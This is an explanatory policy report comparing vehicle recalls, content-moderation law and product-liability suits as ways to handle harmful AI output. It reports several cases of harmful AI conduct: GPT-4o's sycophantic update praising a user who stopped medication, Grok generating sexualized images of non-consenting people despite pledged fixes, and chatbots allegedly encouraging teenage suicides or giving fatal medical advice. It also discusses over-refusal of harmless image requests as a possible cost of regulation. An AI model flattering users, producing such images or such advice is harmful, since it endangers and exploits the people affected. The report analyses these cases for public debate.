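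Waymo's update may not have worked. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an investigation into whether a past remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). A later update may have succeeded where the first one failed, but NHTSA hasn't reached a conclusion.

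The freeway problem came back too. The June recall had changed the software to recognize construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. All 3,871 vehicles had the update by June 29. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 9. The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country.

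Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, which appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo is still working on the repair for closed freeway lanes, so the interim remedy is to keep its cars off freeways. The other recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly obstructed. Its update makes cars respond better when police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Waymo finished the update on November 6, before filing the recall.

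In both the Cruise case and the November freeway case, California's DMV acted before any recall. It didn't have to establish a defect or wait for a remedy, because the companies needed its permission to operate and it could restrict or suspend that permission. People would reasonably call these failures safety problems, but who responded first also depended on California having a permit system.

### What a recall adds to a software update

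The word "recall" suggests that cars must go to a garage, which misleads people when the repair is sent over the air. ABC11's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) carries a correction because an earlier version said Waymo was pulling almost 4,000 cars off the road, when they had kept driving on ordinary streets.

The school-bus and hand-signal recalls were partly just paperwork for updates Waymo would have made anyway, since it completed both before filing. But the filings give outsiders a much better idea of how many cars had the problem, when the company noticed it, and what it changed. Waymo also has to meet a deadline, though it has some control over when the period begins.

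The most useful part of a recall is that a regulator can check a year later whether the fix worked. Waymo thought it had fixed the school bus problem in November 2025, but NHTSA can reopen the question and order the company to do more if the remedy was inadequate. It is unclear whether NHTSA will do so. In the security process, a vendor can mark a flaw as fixed and nobody has a legal duty to check.

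The step of notifying owners largely disappears. Waymo told NHTSA that it didn't need to send any letters because it owns every affected car. That is sensible for owners, but passengers and workers in construction zones don't get letters either.

The pharmacy's chatbot would raise the same difficulty. If the model's developer ran a recall the way carmakers do, it would send the letter to its customer, the pharmacy, and not to the father, who doesn't own the product. Car law partly addresses this by letting NHTSA require a public notice when letters to owners aren't enough. For a chatbot, that notice would be the main benefit of a recall.

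### Can a regulator recall a general-purpose model?

Waymo's driving software is like a chatbot in that the developer controls every copy, updates them remotely, and can't always predict when the system will fail. Waymo's June report describes the defect by what cars may do "under certain circumstances" and gives a general explanation, without identifying a faulty line of code. A recall therefore doesn't require a bug that engineers can locate in the code.

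The bigger obstacle is jurisdiction. NHTSA can act because the software drives a car, but no US agency has comparable power over language models in general.

CPSC is the obvious agency to handle recalls of consumer chatbots, but its statute defines a consumer product as an "article" or a component of one, which most naturally means a physical thing. The commission can deal with software inside a physical product. In 2014 Nest recalled about 440,000 smoke alarms because a wave of the hand could silence them by accident, and the remedy was an update that turned the feature off. A chatbot that people use through a website isn't part of a physical product in the same way. A court might stretch "article" to cover it, but a company facing an expensive recall would have good reason to contest that. The statute also concerns death, injury and illness, so it would fit advice to take a dangerous dose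 much better than a biased hiring recommendation.

To decide whether a product is a medical device, the FDA looks at what its maker intends it to do. A pharmacy that offers a chatbot to work out children's doses is arguably offering a medical device. The firm that supplies the chatbot's general-purpose model probably isn't, as long as it doesn't promote the model for medical use. The FDA might therefore be able to act against one pharmacy's chatbot while the same model kept giving the same answer elsewhere.

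The Federal Trade Commission has come closest to taking a model off the market. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face-recognition models built with users' photos. In 2023 it required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images and the algorithms developed from them, after the chain's cameras wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. But these orders were part of settlements over unfair or deceptive conduct. They didn't create a general duty to report dangerous models, and they required the companies to delete the models instead of repairing them.

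The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, lets national authorities order recalls of consumer products. It covers any "item" and requires makers to take a product's learning functions into account, though it is debatable whether software sold by itself is an item. In a recall, consumers are normally entitled to choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund, though a refund for a free chatbot would be worth nothing.

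The EU AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting the system returned, taking it out of service or disabling it, so a recall can apply even to a system that never leaves the developer's servers. National market-surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, can require the recall of a system that breaks the Act's rules and endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

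For general-purpose models, Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. It can therefore legally seek a model's recall, at least if the developer still controls the model.

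### Weights that nobody can call back

A car recall depends on knowing who has the cars. Makers have to keep lists of owners and record which vehicles they have repaired. Nobody has such a list for an open-weight model, because people who download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can pass copies on to others.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding child sexual abuse images in a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator. The Observatory recommended that people stop distributing versions of the model without added safeguards, where feasible. Runway, the company that had published the model, removed it from the sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024 without explaining why. Other people already had copies and put them back online.

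A regulator could still make hosting sites take down a published model's files and stop companies from building products on them. This would keep the model away from most casual users, but determined users would keep their copies. The power to recall is therefore weakest for releases the developer can't repair, which is a reason to examine those models more carefully before publication.

### The GPT-4o rollback

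On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. In one widely shared exchange, the model congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions over the weekend. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

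In an account published that week, OpenAI wrote that its pre-release tests and a small user trial had gone well. The company had no specific test for flattery. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but it released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's response amounted to a recall, although it wasn't one under the law. The company found the defect and had largely removed it within four days, before a car maker would have had to send NHTSA its first report. The repair reached everyone at once, whereas many owners of recalled cars never take them to the dealer. On speed alone, there would be little reason to involve a regulator.

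But OpenAI could also have said nothing. It had no duty to give anyone a chronology or to show that the older version was acceptable, and it alone judged whether the repair had worked. It also did not have to write to people who might have acted on the model's advice that weekend, even though restoring the old version protects only later users, not someone who has already thrown away their pills.

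### Should a regulator have the power?

The Cruise and Waymo cases are both good arguments for some kind of recall law for models. A company in trouble may leave out the worst part of an incident, as Cruise did, and an enforceable duty to report gives it a reason not to. Waymo is a competent company with every incentive to fix its cars, yet it twice installed an update and then saw similar incidents again. There is little reason to think that language models are easier to repair, so someone outside the company should be able to check whether a fix worked, particularly when hundreds of other products depend on the same model.

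There are also serious arguments against recalling AI models. NHTSA has decades of standards and crash data to help it decide what counts as a defect, but there is no agreed measure of how much flattery makes a chatbot defective. Every large model gives some dangerous answers, so a loose definition would make every large model recallable. An official who disliked a model's political answers might then use a safety defect as a pretext to recall it. Since a model's output is words, any US recall law would also raise the free-speech questions that courts are facing in product liability suits.

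Withdrawing a model can hurt people too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that it brought the older model back for paying customers within days. Some simply liked it, but others had built their work around it. A car owner can usually borrow another car during a repair, but a business that has tested its software with one model can't be sure a substitute will behave the same way.

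Some US lawmakers would rather intervene before deployment. A bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 would bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing program. This requirement is closer to the California DMV's permit than to a recall. The DMV's record suggests that officials can respond faster under a permit system when something goes wrong, but permits also give them more power over products that haven't hurt anyone.

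Most of the benefits seen with Waymo don't require the power to shut down a model. A narrower law could make developers report dangerous defects to a regulator by a deadline, publish what they changed, and face consequences if the repair fails. The deadline should probably start when the company receives the evidence, as it does for consumer products, rather than when a committee classifies the defect. Forced withdrawal could be reserved for severe dangers that the developer can't or won't reduce. For a defect like the wrong dose, the law should also require a notice that parents can see, because they won't be on the developer's customer list.

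## What happens when an AI failure is treated as content to be moderated?

A carmaker that learns of a defect must address it in every affected car. Online services developed under much lighter rules, most of which concerned one post at a time.

In the United States, those rules came out of two lawsuits. CompuServe, an early online service, didn't review what people wrote on its forums, and in 1991 a federal court compared it to a newsstand, which isn't liable for a libel it doesn't know about. Its competitor Prodigy did delete offensive posts. After an anonymous user accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud, a New York court decided in 1995 that Prodigy's moderation made it a publisher, and so potentially liable for what its users wrote. Under these two rulings, an online service apparently faced the least legal risk if it didn't review posts at all.

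Congress changed this in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under its main rule, courts can't treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Another rule protects services that remove material in good faith. The law has exceptions, including federal crimes and intellectual property, but in most cases a service could now moderate as much or as little as it liked, and anyone harmed by a post had to sue its author.

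### From immunity to duties

Copyright owners got a stronger rule under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which requires a host that wants protection from damages to remove a work promptly once the owner sends a valid notice. The uploader can dispute the notice, and the host then restores the work after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. To use this "notice and takedown" system, services had to set up a desk for complaints and a procedure for answering them.

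US law also requires services that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes the reports to police. Services don't have to search for the material, but many do, by comparing uploads with the hashes (short digital fingerprints) of known images.

For most other material, companies made up their own rules. According to the legal scholar Kate Klonick's 2018 history of the subject, Facebook's moderators in 2009 worked from about a page of instructions, plus the general advice to take down anything that made them feel bad. The rules grew much longer, and the largest platforms built "trust and safety" departments with thousands of reviewers. Outsiders could see little of this work. In the 2018 Santa Clara Principles, a group of academics and advocacy organizations asked companies to publish how much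 they removed, tell users why, and let them appeal.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 turned much of this into law. Hosts must accept notices of illegal content and give reasons when they remove something, and online platforms must also hear complaints. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires risk assessments from much smaller services too. The UK act is expected to be fully implemented in mid-2027 (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*).

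Unlike notice and takedown, these risk duties let a regulator find a company at fault for how it runs its service without deciding what should have happened to any particular post.

### One post at a time

Most daily moderation still deals with single items. Suppose a man posts a nude photo of his former girlfriend without her consent. The platform needs a written policy against this that is detailed enough for thousands of reviewers to apply in roughly the same way. Then it has to find the photo. She may report it, software may match its hash to that of a known image, or a classifier may flag it as probable nudity.

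Classifiers struggle to find violations alone because violations are rare. If 1,000 posts out of 10 million break the rule, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, it flags 950 violations and about 100,000 legitimate posts. Someone therefore has to review the photo in context, since it might be legitimate if the woman had posted it herself. The reviewer removes it, restricts who can see it or leaves it up, and the man can appeal. Some months later, the platform counts the photo in a transparency report.

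Content moderation assumes that a third party made the item and that removing it ends the harm. The second assumption was never quite true, because people save and repost images. But hashes helped by letting platforms automatically block copies of photos they had already removed.

A generative AI service makes the content itself at a user's request, so there is no uploader. This also makes it doubtful that Section 230 applies, a question now before the courts. Removing an item does little, because the same request can produce another one, usually different enough that its hash doesn't match. Deleting the answer that gave the father the wrong dose wouldn't protect the next parent. And since the conversation is private, no one else would see the answer and report it.

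Removal statistics also become less useful, because a large number of removals might mean that the company is good at finding bad output or that its model produces a lot of it. Publishing how often forbidden requests succeed would be more informative.

### Grok's images

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. In 2025 it merged with X, the social network where Grok has an account. In late December 2025, X users began replying to photos of women, and in some cases children, asking Grok to put them in bikinis or undress them. Grok posted the edited images publicly under the original photos.

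The nonprofit AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts from December 25 onward that mentioned Grok and found that about half of the images it collected showed people in minimal clothing, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. The New York Times counted 4.4 million images from Grok's account in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them sexualized women. That is about 200,000 sexualized images a day, far too many for people to review one at a time.

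The most widely repeated figures on Grok's sexualized images come from a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days, used an AI classifier to find the sexualized ones, and scaled up the result. It estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The second estimate is based on only 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

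Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports this estimate as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. That overstates the evidence, because the true number could be lower and a sexualized image of a child doesn't always meet the legal definition of that material. The Center also didn't examine the requests, so its estimate of 3 million images includes an unknown number that showed nobody real. These uncertainties don't make the episode much less serious.

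X first responded with ordinary moderation. It promised to remove illegal images and suspend the accounts responsible, and Musk wrote that people who made illegal content with Grok would be treated like people who uploaded it. This approach treats the user as the author and Grok as only a tool. X told the Indian government that it had blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts.

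On January 9, 2026, the company let only paying subscribers request images from Grok's account on X, though anyone could still use the separate Grok app. On January 14 it announced that the account would stop editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes. It also promised to block such images in places where they are illegal, a limit that IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) also reports.

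These changes worked only partly. Reuters reporters gave Grok photos of themselves and their colleagues and asked for sexualized versions, often explaining that the person hadn't consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that still found explicit material on Grok's platform. Much like Waymo's updates, xAI's changes seem to have blocked some ways the failure could occur but missed others.

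### Who acted, and what they asked for

Authorities in many countries took up the case, under quite different laws.

| Authority | Law | What it did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| India's IT ministry | Information Technology Act, which makes platform immunity conditional | On January 2, gave X 72 hours to remove unlawful material, review Grok and report back |
| Indonesia's communications ministry | Rules for operators of online services | Blocked Grok on January 10; restored access on conditions on February 1 |
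| Malaysia's communications regulator | Communications and Multimedia Act | Blocked Grok on January 11; restored access on January 23 after X added safeguards |
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Online Safety Act | Opened a case against X on January 12; narrowed it on October 14; still open |
| California's attorney general | State laws on deepfake pornography, child abuse material and unfair competition | Opened an inquiry on January 14; sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on January 16 |
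| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opened a case against X on January 26; still pending in early December |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Data protection law | Opened a case against X and xAI on February 3 |

The Philippines also blocked Grok for several days in January, and French police searched X's Paris offices in February as part of a criminal investigation. The images were plainly content, but privacy regulators, telecoms regulators and prosecutors each found grounds to act under their own laws, without first having to agree on what to call the problem.

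Many of these authorities wanted changes to Grok as well as the removal of images. Malaysia's regulator complained that X relied mainly on users to report bad images and hadn't dealt with the risks in the tool's design. India asked for a review of Grok's technical controls. In a letter, California demanded that xAI stop creating the images, since deleting existing ones wouldn't prevent new ones.

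The British case concerns X's precautions more than any particular image. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists duties to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it swiftly. Ofcom is also asking whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). That update would have been a good time to test how Grok handled photos of children.

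Ofcom also adapted its methods, announcing an audit of how X and Grok behave in which researchers use accounts and devices that Ofcom controls (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). This is closer to product testing than to reviewing posts. On January 15 Ofcom called X's changes a "welcome development" (CMS, *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*), but it kept the case open. In October it set aside the part about children's access to pornography, after X fixed a gap in its age checks that was not directly connected to the Grok reports. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

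Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act without assessing Grok, its built-in chatbot, in any of them, and that one report called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". The duty to assess risk has little effect if a company can leave a built-in chatbot out of its assessment.

Malaysia got new safeguards in 12 days, while the European and British cases have taken most of a year without a decision. But Malaysia had to cut off every Grok user to get them, including people who had never asked for such a picture. Ofcom would need a court order to block a service, and it wrote in its February 2026 update that it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely because they could affect freedom of expression.

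Since December 2, 2026, the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that providers can't put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against making such material. A company without these safeguards would presumably break the rule even if it deleted every illegal image within minutes.

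Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs another rule when it hasn't finished enforcing the ones it has. That is a fair objection in the case of X. But the DSA's risk duties apply only to very large services, so they wouldn't cover a small app whose only function is to generate fake nudes of real people.

### Forty-eight hours to remove an image

The main federal response in the United States is the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The act criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to let victims request removal. A valid request identifies the image and includes a signature, contact details and a good-faith statement that the person didn't consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission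 (FTC) enforces this duty.

This is a clear improvement for someone whose fake nude is spreading on a social network. Section 230 had left her dependent on the platform's own policy, but she can now cite a deadline that the platform must meet.

The act would still not have covered much of what happened with Grok. It defines intimate images by nudity or sexual conduct, so a fake picture of a woman in a bikini generally falls outside it. The removal duty applies mainly to services that exist to share users' posts, which probably excludes an image generator that shows its output only to the person who asked. The duty also applies to one image at a time, so a victim can have a fake removed within two days, but she can't use the act to make the developer stop the model from producing another.

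The UK has a similar deadline in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, 2026. It requires companies to remove intimate images within 48 hours and prevent people from uploading them again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) notes that individuals who fail to comply can face criminal liability. The act also makes it a crime to make or supply a "nudification tool", whereas the Take It Down Act covers only the images.

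### Chatbots that host no posts

Ofcom could investigate X but not the standalone Grok app, at least over the creation of illegal images. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. According to Ofcom's February update, the act doesn't cover a chatbot at all if its users can't interact with one another, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Even when the act covers a chatbot, it usually doesn't cover an image the chatbot makes without searching the web, unless the image is pornographic or users can share it with each other on the service.

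The same model could make the same picture in two places, and the duties on illegal content would apply only where other people could see it. Whether the content regulator could act depended on how the service worked, even if the picture was called harmful content.

The UK government promised to "move fast to shut a legal loophole", Tech Policy Press reports in *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*. The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers extend the online safety rules by regulation, and Stephenson Harwood notes in *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* that this power covers any internet service that can produce AI-generated content. Members of Parliament rejected a tougher proposal to criminalize developers of harmful chatbots, Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*.

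The gap remains for now. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announces a consultation that runs from December 8, 2026, to January 26, 2027, with regulations to follow later in 2027. The consultation covers which services the rules should apply to and what they should require, so both could still change a good deal.

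Before the new power became law, Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for children's safety online, objected in the House of Lords that it didn't define a chatbot and dealt only with illegal material (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). She added that a child harmed by a chatbot has no one to go to for help, because Ofcom has no duty to take up individual complaints and the police have no perpetrator to pursue.

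The EU stretched an existing category to cover ChatGPT when the Commission designated it a "very large online search engine" on August 31, 2026. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT answers users' queries, including by searching the web, according to Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The risks it must assess include harm to users' physical and mental well-being, whether or not the output is illegal, so dangerous medical advice would seem to count.

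The pharmacy's chatbot would mostly fall outside both laws. It looks up doses on the web, so it might qualify as a search service in Britain, but a wrong dose isn't illegal content, and the rules protecting children wouldn't cover the father. In the EU, it would need 45 million monthly users before anyone could require a systemic risk assessment. A content regulator would have much stronger grounds to act if the chatbot had sent him a prohibited image.

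### The free-speech objection

Some people think regulators should stay out of content moderation as much as possible. A platform that can be penalized for leaving up an illegal post, but not for removing a legal one, has good reason to remove anything doubtful. The Take It Down Act makes this worse by protecting companies that remove lawful images in good faith while giving the person who posted them no right to appeal, whereas copyright law lets posters dispute a removal by filing a counter-notice.

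Officials may also abuse the power to have content removed. In March 2025 President Trump told Congress that he would use the Take It Down Act for himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. The act covers only intimate images, so he couldn't properly use it against ordinary criticism. But a reviewer with many requests and a 48-hour deadline may not check them carefully, and the president appoints the commissioners of the FTC, which enforces the act.

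Rules for AI models raise the worry earlier, because when a model refuses a request, there is no picture for anyone to see and argue is harmless. A model cautious enough never to undress a real person in an image might also refuse to draw a politician in swimming trunks for a cartoon, or to illustrate a leaflet about breast cancer.

Supporters of regulation reply that design duties needn't target anyone's viewpoint. When Ofcom opened the X case, it said it doesn't tell platforms which posts to take down. Its codes include measures such as an easy-to-find complaints process and enough trained moderators. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission made preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests remedies such as verifying advertisers' identities, which would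 apply to scammers regardless of their political views.

This reply works well for Grok. A rule against undressing real people in images depends on whether the person consented, and a regulator can test whether a model follows it without judging anyone's political views.

The distinction between regulating design and regulating content is less convincing for some kinds of harm. In November 2026 the Commission made preliminary findings about TikTok's recommendations, which Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, describes as repeatedly showing users similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The proceedings concern the design of the feed, but somebody still has to decide that a run of sad videos is harmful, and some of those videos may be honest accounts of depression that help viewers. The DSA's risk duties can also cover disinformation,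 and a regulator can hardly judge whether a company did enough about false claims without some view of which claims are false.

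## Do courts treat a chatbot's harmful answer as a defective product or as speech?

In the United States, a company that is sued usually begins by asking the judge to dismiss the case. At this stage, the judge assumes the plaintiff's account of the facts is true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. If the father sued over the wrong dose, the pharmacy or the firm that supplied its model could argue that the chatbot's answer was speech, which the First Amendment protects, or somebody else's content, for which Section 230 gives immunity. If the judge agreed, the case could end before the father obtained any of the company's internal emails.

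If the judge treats the chatbot as a product, the father can argue that its design was defective or that it came without an adequate warning. The case then usually moves to discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The father could learn whether anyone had tested the chatbot on children's doses, and what the company did with the results. Companies often settle to avoid discovery, so a ruling at the dismissal stage can be worth a lot of money even if no court decides whether the chatbot was defective.

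American courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under one, a design is defective if the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and usually consider whether the maker could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The wrong dose would probably count as a defect under both tests, since no parent expects ten times the right amount and the maker could check answers against a drug reference at little cost. But the father would have difficulty persuading a court to apply either test to a chatbot's words.

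### A mushroom guide and a speed filter

In 1988, Wilhelm Winter and Cynthia Zheng relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled for the publisher. It held that product liability law covers physical things, so the ideas in a book aren't a product even when they are wrong. The judges worried that strict liability would make people afraid to share ideas and theories. They also held that the publisher had no duty to check the guide's accuracy.

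The same opinion helps plaintiffs a little. Earlier courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, and the judges in *Winter* accepted this because a pilot uses a chart much like a compass. They added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. The father would therefore compare the pharmacy's chatbot to the chart, while the pharmacy would compare it to the mushroom guide.

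Plaintiffs rely more on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), from the same appeals court. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car ran off the road at more than 100 miles per hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that showed their speed. Two of the families alleged that many users expected a reward in the app for passing 100, and that Snap knew this. A lower court dismissed the suit under Section 230. The appeals court revived it because the parents were suing over a feature Snap had designed, not over anything a user had posted, and Snap could have removed that feature without editing anyone's messages.

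The court decided only that Snap had no immunity and left open whether the filter was defective. The case is also easier than most chatbot suits, because a speedometer can tempt a driver to speed regardless of what anyone writes.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users converse with invented characters. One imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. According to the complaint, as AEI recounts it, that chatbot asked him to come home to it, he asked whether he could come right now, and it urged him to, moments before he died. A filter for talk of suicide would not have caught those words.

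His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies that October, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, their former employer, which supplied the company with cloud services. In its motion to dismiss, excerpted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), Character Technologies compared the case to failed suits that blamed music, films and video games for suicides. It also argued that the app was a service and that product liability law doesn't cover intangible ideas.

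Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit continue on May 21, 2025.

| Claim | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Could proceed over defects in the app, but not over ideas or expressions in it |
| Negligence | Could proceed |
| Wrongful death | Could proceed |
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Could proceed |
| Unjust enrichment | Could proceed |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed |
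| Product liability and aiding and abetting, against Google | Could proceed |

The product liability ruling is narrower than some accounts of it. One headline read *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, and the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, wrote that Character's language model was a product. But Judge Conway called the app a product only so far as the claims came from defects in it and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* lists those defects as the failure to confirm users' ages and the lack of controls for excluding indecent content. On this reading, Garcia could sue over the app's admission of a 14-year-old, but perhaps not over what the chatbot told him.

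Conway also left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. The law professor Eric Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the defendants made the unusual choice to rely on their users' right to receive speech instead of their own right to publish. Conway agreed that Character could raise its users' rights. But she found that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as Futurism reported, and she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that they were. The company might have won the point later with a better explanation.

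She also left open whether the missing age check had caused the death and how much Google had actually contributed. Goldman thought the evidence about Google could change the result before trial. She did not rule on Section 230, because Character hadn't raised it in its motion.

A defendant in federal court can't automatically appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, supported an early appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), but the parties settled in January 2026 and no appeals court reviewed the ruling, according to *The Listener’s First Amendment*. Other courts therefore don't have to follow it. Character had already stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares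 Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company declared bankruptcy in October 2026. Some other company will therefore probably have to take the question to an appeals court.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

That company may well be OpenAI, which Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT guided him on a method of suicide and offered to help write a note, and that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nothing stopped the conversations. The monitoring allegation is a better design argument than a missing age check, since it concerns a warning system whose alerts led to no action.

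The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* pleads defective design and failure to warn twice, once under strict product liability and once as negligence. The repetition is sensible because a negligence claim can survive even if the judge decides that ChatGPT isn't a product.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk for years before using it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. ThePrint reports that the family's lawyer found this "disturbing" because, in the lawyer's view, Adam had used ChatGPT just as OpenAI had programmed it to work. These defenses have little to do with free speech and resemble those a manufacturer would raise if a customer were injured while using its product.

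In February 2026 a California judge put Raine and similar suits into one coordinated proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (California Superior Court, 2026), though that title doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is a product. The proceeding began with 12 cases, eight of which were described in the motion behind it. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports that five of those eight involve deaths and only two involve minors. The other three people who died were 23, 26 and 48, so their families would get little help from the defects that Conway accepted in Garcia, which were largely about protecting children.

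*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more suits filed in October that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join the coordinated proceeding. In another suit, similar to the father's, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They accuse it of effectively practicing medicine without a license, which is not quite a product claim or a speech claim.

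OpenAI still argues that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, "much less a defective one", as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* puts it. The company made this argument to a federal court in three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It also argued that chatbots aren't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. A victim's widow replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

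### Losing the label without losing the case

Courts have rejected the product label but let lawsuits continue on other grounds. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), families sued several platforms for designing their apps to addict children. Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed the product liability claims but allowed the negligence claims, which depend on whether a company took reasonable care and don't require a product. The case went on to discovery and trial, and in March 2026 a jury in that proceeding found Meta and YouTube negligent.

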